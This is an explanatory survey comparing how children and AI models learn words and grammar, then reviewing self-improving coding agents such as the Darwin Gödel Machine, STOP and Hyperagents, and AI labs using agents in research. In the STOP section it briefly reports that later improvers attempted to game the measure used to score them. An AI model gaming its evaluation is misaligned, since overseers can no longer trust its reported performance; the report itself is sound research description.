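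The network has two parts. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar when they did not. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, give the calculation for a later version. If *s*ᵢ is the similarity between a frame and utterance *i*, the network's probability that the two belong together is

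*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / 0.07) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / 0.07)

where the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. The penalty is −log *p* for the right utterance, as in pretraining, except that the network chooses among utterances instead of words. Suppose a batch contains three utterances, and all have a similarity of 0.3 to a frame showing a ball. The right one then has a probability of one third. If training raises its similarity to 0.5 and lowers one of the others to 0.2, its probability rises to 0.93. A second penalty works in the other direction, from each utterance to the frames.

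No single pair shows what "ball" means, because the frame may also contain a table and a cat, or no ball at all. But over hundreds of examples, balls are in view more often when someone says "ball" than when nobody does, so linking the word to the object lowers the penalty.

Vong and colleagues tested the network much as psychologists test infants. They gave it a word and four images and had it choose the image that best matched the word. One test used images from the child's own videos, and the other used photographs of single objects on a white background.

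| Network | Child's surroundings (22 words) | Objects on white (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with the image part left random | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Image part with labelled examples added | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

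The shuffled version did little better than guessing, so the network must have learned from what people said while particular things were in view. Its near tie with CLIP in the first test is less impressive than it looks, because many of those frames are ambiguous and CLIP also did badly on words such as "floor" and "hand". On clear photographs, CLIP made almost no mistakes, while the child-trained network got more than half right for only 16 of the 64 words. It had learned something about cups and balls in general, but much more about how things looked in one home.

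Some of the network's mistakes had an obvious source. It linked the word "hand" to sand because the child's family mostly said the word while he was playing with sand. A child has other evidence of what the word means, such as the feel of his own hand. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, said that the words the network learned easily were not the ones children learn most quickly.

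### Whether this counts as learning language

In the same article, the computational linguist Eva Portelance objected that the study covered only nouns for physical objects. Language also has verbs, structure and abstract concepts, which children begin to grasp early. The network's design supports her objection. The network represents an utterance by averaging the numbers for its words, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same representation. No amount of video could have taught it who did what to whom.

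Some theories hold that children could not begin learning words without built-in assumptions, such as that different words have different meanings. The experiment by Vong and colleagues shows that a fairly general network can begin without them. They did not claim that children learn this way, or that association is enough for the rest of language, and they pointed out that still frames probably make verbs harder to learn. Their result is a good answer to those theories for the first nouns, but it does not change the argument about grammar.

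The first child's data might also have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake therefore used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including the first, and trained separate networks on each child's data. In a new test of 41 words with frames from the same child's videos, the best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. All three had learned some words, and what they learned partly carried over to video from the other children's homes. On the white-background photographs, however, the networks for the two new children averaged only 30 and 28 per cent.

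Training on about three and a half times as much data from the same child as the original study had used raised accuracy on the 22 words only from 57 to 63 per cent. Vong and Lake suspected that it mattered more how often the speech matched what the child was seeing. In the lowest-scoring child's recordings, the parents were often discussing something that was not in view. Using CLIP to count well-matched pairs of utterances and images, Vong and Lake found 9,320 for the first child, 3,514 for the second and 3,223 for the lowest-scoring one. This ranking fits their explanation, but three children are too few to confirm it, and the second child scored almost as high as the first with little more than a third as many well-matched pairs.

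### BabyLM

Researchers have tested how well models learn grammar from small amounts of text mainly through the BabyLM Challenge. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a community effort, started in 2023, to build good language models from a realistic number of words. One track allows 10 million words of training text and another allows 100 million. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would take about 1.4 to 5 years to hear 10 million words and 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million. Entrants may train their models on the text ten times, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

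The training text resembles a child's experience more closely in amount than in content. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first year's text was of a kind children plausibly encounter. It also cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French and German.

A common test gives the model pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Small models do well on many such pairs. They have more trouble with long-distance relations, such as the one between "chase" and its object "what" in "What did the dog chase?", and often fail to extend them to new constructions.

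In 2025 a masked language model won the 10-million-word track, judged on language tasks. Such a model learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and the choice of hidden words changed as this one trained. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that new architectures and training objectives did better than curriculum learning, in which a model gets easier material first. Earlier rounds had given somewhat more support to imitating how children learn. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), written by a participant, concluded from those rounds that some inspiration from human language learning could help, as could recombining the data in new ways.

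For the 2026 round, the organisers added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*) and folded the separate tracks for images and for learning from a larger model into the two main ones (BabyLM, 2026). On a model page at FriendliAI, one entrant reports an unofficial average of about 45 to 47 in the multilingual track, against 38.9 for the best baseline model. The entry chose the grammatical English sentence 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would get half. It scored 58 per cent on judging whether one English sentence followed from another, where guessing would get about a third.

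Reviewing the first round, Wilcox (2025) concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, but not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. The 2025 winner, for example, learned to use the end of a sentence to guess a word hidden in the middle, which a child who hears the sentence once, in order, cannot do. BabyLM therefore weakens the claim that learning grammar requires trillions of words, but provides less evidence about how children learn it.

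### Comparing a child's words with a model's

A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 14,000 to 50,000 times what the ten-year-old has heard.

These ratios compare only the amount of input, without accounting for what the model and the child can do as a result. A model trained on a trillion words can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry, which a ten-year-old cannot. Nobody knows how much of that text the model would need just to match the child's command of language, but BabyLM suggests far less than a trillion words.

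Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. If a child is awake for half of each day, sampling its view once a second gives about 16 million images a year, though most are nearly the same as the one before. Touch adds information about weight, texture and temperature. A child can also act and see what happens. Someone who only watches may notice that a lamp goes on whenever a person stands by the door, while a toddler who reaches the switch can find out what turns it on.

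Evolution gives children a head start on learning. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and that has to specify the whole body. This is far too little to store a large collection of facts, but it could encode a good learning rule and a useful starting arrangement of the brain. Language models also get a head start, though a smaller one, because engineers chose their architecture after years of trying others. Counts of training words don't include those trials.

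Language models became broad mainly by training on what people had written about their own experiences, such as measuring boiling points, losing court cases and debugging programs. This gives a model wide knowledge without making it repeat the work, but a child's generality lies more in being able to learn things that nobody has prepared for the child. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that present AI systems rely on engineers for this, because engineers collect the data, choose the training method and rebuild the model when the world changes.

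### Learning in a prompt and learning that lasts

Dupoux and colleagues write that models, once in use, learn "essentially *nothing*". This is a fair description of the weights in a typical language model, but the model can still use new information in its prompt. If a user types that a "dax" is a cup with two handles, then asks how many handles three daxes have, a good model will answer six, although its training data never used the word in this sense. Pretraining encourages this ability because documents often define a term and then use it, and a network that picks up new terms predicts the rest of the document better.

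The model can use the definition only while it remains in the prompt. Working through a thousand definitions this way does not prepare it any better for the next one.

An external memory, such as the notes a harness saves, avoids part of this problem without risking old skills. But the system has to find the right note at the right time, and notes suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. Reading about how to ride a bicycle does not replace practice, and a model may likewise need many examples, rather than a written explanation, to become good at an unfamiliar kind of problem.

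Changing the weights would make the learning last, but it can also erase what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose the first task requires *a* + *b* = 4, and training produces *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. The second task requires *a* = 5 and does not involve *b*. Training on the second task alone raises *a* to 5 and leaves *b* at 2, so the sum becomes 7 and the network fails the first task. Changing *b* to −1 would satisfy both tasks, but nothing in the second task's data pushes *b* in that direction.

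Alternating between the tasks during training would find those values. Pretraining avoids most forgetting this way, since it mixes all its subjects from the start. Vong and Lake also shuffled each child's recordings and went through them up to a hundred times, whereas a child has to learn from experiences that come once and in order.

Developers who want to add knowledge later can mix in some of the old material, if they still have it. They can also freeze most weights and train only a small set, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. Freezing protects what the old weights hold but leaves less room for new learning. A third method is context distillation. The model first answers questions with the new information in its prompt, and training then adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers without that information. *Can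 a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) draws on work of this kind from 2026 and on research into why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than some other training methods.

*In-Cell Learning* (August 2026) shows how forgetting and limited room can combine. To save memory, developers often ship a model with each weight rounded to one of a few permitted values, each of which stands for a small range, or cell, of exact values. The paper's method lets a model learn by moving its weights only within their cells, so rounding them again always restores the shipped file exactly. The experiment put a model through four tasks in succession, and none of the roughly 1.4 billion weights checked after each task had left its cell.

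The learning held up less well. After the three later tasks, the model kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first. If each later task did equal damage, it erased about a third of what remained. Each update also used up about 17.5 per cent of the remaining room for new learning. At that rate, about 10 per cent of the room would be left after twelve updates (0.825¹²). The room shrinks because the method confines the weights to their cells, so other methods may not have this problem, but the forgetting is common in models trained on one task after another. The experiment also did not test whether the model could keep up as the kind of data it met changed, which is a large part of the purpose of continual learning.

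By 2026 models could keep notes indefinitely and update their weights several times, but in this experiment the updates made them lose much of what they had learned first. People can usually learn a new skill without losing so much of an old one.

### What may give children their advantage

One explanation is that children start with useful structure. *Your Body as a Tool to Learn Second Language Vocabulary* contrasts Noam Chomsky's theory that people are born with a faculty specifically for language with Elizabeth Bates and Jeffrey Elman's view that language emerges from general abilities such as memory and pattern recognition. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake and three colleagues argued more broadly that people have some grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals from very early in life. In their view, this lets people learn later things from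 few examples, and machines would need something similar.

Lake's later work with Vong is evidence against the need for special machinery to learn a first set of nouns, but not against the broader idea. The evidence from infants is also hard to interpret. By three or four months, babies expect hidden objects to still exist, which is early enough to suggest that they are born ready to form this expectation. But by then they have spent hundreds of hours awake and looking around, so they may have learned it from experience.

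Active exploration is another possible advantage. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of walking. Babies start by rolling, crawling, standing and falling rather than by copying adults, and each attempt teaches them what their own movements do. A child can also choose the experience that will teach it most, by turning a toy over or dropping it again, while a network trained on a fixed set of data can't choose what it learns from. The head-camera network is a partial exception, because the child had already decided where to look and the recordings therefore carried some of the benefit of his curiosity.

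Adults help too, often by talking about what a child is already attending to. According to *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds*, such interaction directs infants to the parts of their experience that matter for the language they are learning. Feedback seems to help children remember a new word after they have worked out its meaning. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds saw two familiar objects and a new one and heard the new object's name. They picked the right object more than 70 per cent of the time, which shows that children can work out what a new word means by elimination. But five minutes later, children who had received no feedback could only guess which object the name belonged to, while those who had received feedback did better.

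Dupoux and colleagues think the main advantage comes from several learning systems working together. System A learns by observation. It explains, for example, why six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart but by nine months have specialized in human faces. It can build general descriptions from large amounts of data, but it cannot decide what data to seek, and it has trouble telling a cause from a coincidence. System B learns by acting. It can discover new solutions, but it needs many attempts, especially when many actions are possible.

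Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. In one experiment, an Atari-playing program first learned a compact description of the screen by observation, then learned to play about as well as a program whose designers had described the game's state by hand. Actions, in turn, can produce the observations that System A needs.

The third part, System M, would decide when to watch, when to act and what to learn from. Engineers now make these decisions for most AI systems. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child play with it, follow an adult's instructions or just think about it, and can switch between these without being told to. Dupoux and colleagues propose finding a good System M by a process like evolution. An inner loop would let an agent learn over its lifetime, and an outer loop would adjust what the next agent starts with, much as Turing wanted an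 experimenter to do with child machines.

The paper proposes a plan but doesn't test it, and the outer loop could require a lot of computation because each trial takes a whole lifetime of learning. The plan usefully brings the other explanations together. The outer loop would find the innate structure, System B handles exploration, and System M can select learning from a teacher. This breadth also makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any childlike ability fits somewhere in it. Experiments that add one ingredient at a time to the same network would better show which ingredients matter.

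### Tasks that young children find easy

Visual tests can compare models with children while relying less on reading. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 388 visual questions that need little knowledge or language. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a pile, finding two identical patterns and working out how an object looks from the side. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent. Of the late-2025 models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best with 49.7 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2, although models of this generation did well on university-level questions about images.

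Children took a shorter test of 20 questions during one school lesson, with 20 children in each of four age groups. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the test can't reliably match a model to an exact age. The comparison with adults, who answered the full set of questions, is more reliable.

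Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into something like words too early. In one question, three winding lines connected pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in sentences, switched to the wrong line where two crossed, and matched two of the three items to the wrong bins. A person would follow each line by eye. Shapes that differ only in a slight curve cause similar trouble, because a short description of one also fits the other.

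If words are the obstacle, models should do better when they can draw their answers. Chen and colleagues tried this with image generators on 280 adapted questions. The best generator got 18.3 per cent right, and none solved a single maze. Drawing was clearly not enough by itself, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because the generators were different models answering a somewhat different set of questions.

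In one kind of line-following question, Gemini scored 83 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 56 per cent and most of the other models scored zero. Such large differences between models of similar age suggest that training or design can supply at least some of the missing skill. The results therefore do not show a fixed limit on the visual abilities of such networks.

These models had also seen far more images than any child, and of very different kinds. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) allows a closer comparison by training models on the same head-camera recordings that Vong and Lake used and testing them on ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children. Because these models don't have an excess of web data, any shortfall against a child would have to come from the way they learn, the small fraction of the child's life that the camera recorded, or the lack of touch and movement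 in the recordings.

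## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does part of the work that engineers normally do to improve an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own harness, the software that lets its language model read, write and run code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a rewrite only after proving that it helps, whereas the DGM tests each rewrite by scoring the agent on programming problems. The name refers to Darwin because the program keeps many versions of the agent and lets them branch, roughly as evolution does.

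### One round of the search

The search starts with one deliberately simple agent. Its model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and its harness has two tools. One runs commands. The other can display or overwrite a whole file, but nothing smaller. Each round then has five steps:

1. Choose a parent. The program picks an agent from its archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
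2. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem it failed to solve, then proposes one general improvement. It writes the proposal as if a user were requesting a feature.
3. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child. It attempts 10 programming problems, and 50 more if it does well enough.
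5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In step 1, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of problems it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the problems and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. This gives weaker agents a chance, because a change that lowers the score may still make a better change possible later. In one run, the line that led to the best agent fell below its parent's score at rounds 4 and 56.

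People supplied the starting agent and set the rules for choosing parents and testing children. They also wrote the instructions for the diagnosis, which told o1 to propose tools that would work on any project. The agents could not change these rules or instructions. The diagnosis also included the hidden tests for the failed problem, so answers could have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the edits and found no sign of a leak.

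### What 80 rounds achieved

The researchers ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real requests for changes to open-source Python projects, and the agent has to edit the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot's problems span several programming languages, and most need changes to only one file. On Polyglot, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the problems and Claude to edit their own code.

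| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (problems used in the search) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On all of Polyglot, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent and the starting agent 14.2. The best agent's score probably fell from 38 per cent because it was picked from many agents using a small set of problems, which favours an agent that happens to suit those problems.

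The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one with a fixed editor. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, while testing it on 60 Polyglot problems cost about $5.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. Epoch AI rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI found in an audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. The final score of 50 per cent is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The rise from 20 per cent is more informative, because the same model powered the first and last agents. A better harness may have helped the model use an answer it remembered,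 but memory alone cannot explain the difference.

The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a problem, take account of earlier attempts, and call a model to choose the best solution. The resulting agent was comparable to the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench score the benchmark's team had reproduced, but behind the best closed ones. On Polyglot, it did much better than the agent Aider, which its developer had been testing on that benchmark for about a year.

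Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved agents to other models and to the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Then tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
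| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The harness evolved on SWE-bench is clearly useful elsewhere, since it did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there. The last two rows are much weaker evidence, although Zhang and colleagues took them as a sign that the improvements carry over between models. The gain in each of these rows is about three of Polyglot's 225 problems, which could easily be chance.

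Those rows also show how much the score depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of o3-mini, the starting agent scored 32.0 per cent on Polyglot, slightly more than the evolved agent scored with o3-mini after 80 rounds of work on the harness.

### Whether the agent got better at improving itself

Zhang and colleagues argued that agents in their system that score higher on programming problems also make better edits to their own code, because editing an agent's code is a programming task. A higher score does not by itself show that the edits are better.

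Their comparisons give the argument some support. When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, but the gains soon tapered off. When each agent edited itself, the score rose by 30. The edits were also less often destructive. About 41 of the 80 children in the full version could still edit code, against 26 with the fixed editor. These figures come from one SWE-bench run of each version, so some of the difference may be luck. (Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.)

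The transfer tests show that the evolved harness solves problems well under new conditions, but not that it is good at improving harnesses. One could test that by giving the old and new agents the same program to improve and comparing the results.

An earlier system used a score of roughly this kind to guide its search. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, then

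*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*u*, *I*ₜ₋₁)

where *u* scores an improver by how well it improves programs for some other task. The task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings.

The average score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the loop apparently helps only if the model is good enough. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good candidates. One improver, produced after four rounds, beat the original on five new tasks. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. In one version of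 the experiment, later improvers also included attempts to game the measure used to score them.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that an improver that is better at other tasks may not be better at improving itself. They did not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same.

### Hyperagents

In the DGM, the diagnosis step is fixed and written for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagent did not control the choice of parents or the tests.

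This brought no advantage on Polyglot, where Hyperagents went from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the DGM's. The difference appeared in other kinds of work, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper on AI. The original DGM scored a median of zero on that task, and 59 per cent after the researchers rewrote its diagnosis step by hand for the new tasks. Hyperagents reached 71 per cent without that help, although their lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant.

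The researchers also directly tested how well agents could make improvements. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, and had them build an agent for a new task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each had 50 rounds, with its method of improvement frozen so that only skill it already had could help. The table gives the median gain in accuracy.

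| What carried over from the earlier run | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| An agent from the customised DGM | 0 points |
| A hyperagent's task agent only | 10 points |
| A hyperagent's meta agent only | 62 points |
| The whole hyperagent | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that does the improving. This is the best evidence from any of these systems that a program learned to improve programs and could apply that skill to something new. But the size of the gain is somewhat misleading, because the starting task agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and a meta agent could raise the score a lot just by fixing the format.

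Most of what the meta agents had invented was good record-keeping. They wrote code to track the scores of each generation and kept notes on why changes had worked. In one note, they recorded that generation 55 rejected too many papers and generation 64 was better balanced. In another, they recorded that a later change had overcorrected, so that the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers. EURISKO also kept records of how its heuristics performed, but Lenat had designed its record-keeping system.

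It is less clear whether this skill compounds. In a longer experiment, hyperagents kept modifying their own methods for 200 rounds on the grading task. Most of the head start had disappeared by the end, when those with earlier experience scored 64 per cent and those without it 61, a difference that was not significant. In the growth model used earlier, this would fit a *k* below 1, meaning that each improvement leads to less than one further improvement. It would also fit a test on which further progress is hard for any agent, since a grader designed by people scored only 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

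### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

The systems described so far do not change the underlying language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in the same month as the DGM, has affected the training of the models it uses, though only indirectly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and, typically, an evaluator that scores solutions. Two Gemini models then propose changes, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for better ideas. The evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve evolves a solution to the user's problem in this way, without changing its own code.

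Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives these results:

- A rule for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It had been in use for more than a year.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one routine in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
- FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, ran up to 32.5 per cent faster.
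- A rewritten arithmetic circuit dropped some unnecessary bits, and Google included it in the design of a coming AI chip.
- A new method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best known method in this setting, from 1969, needs 49.
- On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and beat it in 20 per cent of cases.

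These are Google's own figures. The second result is the one that feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini and helped train Gemini faster. But the routine it sped up by 23 per cent probably took up only about 5 per cent of training time, since the total fell by just 1 per cent. Even making the routine infinitely fast would therefore save only about 5 per cent. To keep shortening training, AlphaEvolve would have to find savings in many other places, each with its own limit.

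A 1 per cent saving also doesn't make the next discovery much easier. If Google used all of it for more training, it could do about 1 per cent more, and the model might be very slightly better at finding the next saving. On this evidence, the loop through training time has a *k* far below 1. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, so the engineers can use the time saved for other work.

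That process still depends on people to choose the problem, decide what counts as a good answer and put the result to use. This work can be slow even when the search is fast. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Whether the gains continue

Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, claims in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such systems keep improving as they get more computing power, but the scientific paper leaves open whether a longer run would have improved the system further. Later systems have scored higher, partly because they search better and partly because they use newer models.

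The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* rates a potential parent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of problems and its descendants average 30 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 60 per cent. If both had the same number of children, the DGM would favour A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B because it seems a better starting point for further edits. This is closer to selecting for the ability to improve. The method outperformed earlier ones with less computing. An agent it evolved with GPT-5 mini matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite when run on GPT-5.

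*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the editing agent diagnoses failures. The system can show the editing agent two of its own attempts at different problems, or another agent's attempt at the same problem. If a task depends on five features of the harness, any of the five could have caused a single failure. A second failure with the same cause, on a task that shares only one of those features, points to that feature. With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the harness alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same harness scored 96.9 per cent with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

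*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 78.3 per cent for this system and 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. The two systems used different models, so the gap does not show which search is better.

Scores like these can't show whether improvement is compounding, for a reason that Liu and colleagues' own mathematical model makes clear. They treat an agent as having *L* features, of which *d* are wrong. A task that needs *m* of the features succeeds only if all *m* are right, which happens with probability about

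((*L* − *d*) / *L*)ᵐ

If a harness has 100 features and each task needs five of them, reducing the number of wrong features from 50 to 40 raises the score from 3 to 8 per cent, while reducing it from 10 to 0 raises the score from 59 to 100 per cent. Ten repairs raise the score far more at the end than at the start, even if every repair takes the same effort. The score can therefore rise faster and faster while the agent gets no better at improving itself, then stop rising because nothing is left to repair. The perfect harness is an assumption of the model, but a benchmark does have a maximum score, and 93 per cent is close to it.

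By contrast, Zhang and colleagues conclude in their introspection paper that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". That fits the cases they cite in which models revise their own answers without outside feedback, but it is too strong for coding agents with good tests. These agents' runs mostly stop after a set number of rounds or near the top of a benchmark, so they may not show whether improvement would have continued. Nobody has shown indefinite gains, either. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports improvement for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, but describes the result as "not open-ended self-improvement" because the edits were limited and the benchmarks fixed.

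One response is to let the tests change too. Zhang and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the evaluators together with the agents, but holds the measure fixed for a period at a time to give the agents a stable target. This could avoid the ceiling of a fixed benchmark, but it also makes progress harder to judge, because a rising score may mean that the agents have improved or that the evaluation has become easier.

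The other obvious limit is the frozen model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expected that a DGM could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this for later because training is expensive. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) took a step in that direction in *SIA*, where a "Feedback-Agent" updates both the harness and the weights of another agent. Changing both worked better than changing the harness alone on all three of their benchmarks, which suggests that fixed weights were limiting the other systems. But the agent that receives the new weights is built for a particular task and does not do the improving itself. Hyperagents do rewrite their own method of improvement, but they leave the weights alone.

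## AI laboratories using their models to build the next ones

The laboratories that develop language models change the weights by training new models, and in 2026 they used their existing models for much of that work. Researchers still decide what to try and which results to act on. They hand parts of the job to coding agents, which write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The laboratories use the changes that work to train the next model, which powers the next generation of agents.

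### Who does what

OpenAI gave the first detailed account of this loop in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used a framework from the research institute Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), researchers gave agents more work across these phases between January and August, but agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

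Most of the ideas still came from people. In November OpenAI asked its specialists who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them, though models had helped to carry them out. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. These are people's recollections of their own work, and it is often hard to tell who had an idea first in a long exchange. Even so, the pretraining specialists' answers matter because a model gets most of its breadth from pretraining.

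In August, agents ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents working at once. The figure doesn't measure output, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher works. By October the figure had reached 5.7 a day for each researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at a time.

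The cost of running the agents rose even faster. The table gives daily use per researcher at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

### How much of the work Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's measured research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL4 the AI leads a piece of work under human supervision, and at AL5 it is fully autonomous. Anthropic put none of the work at AL5.

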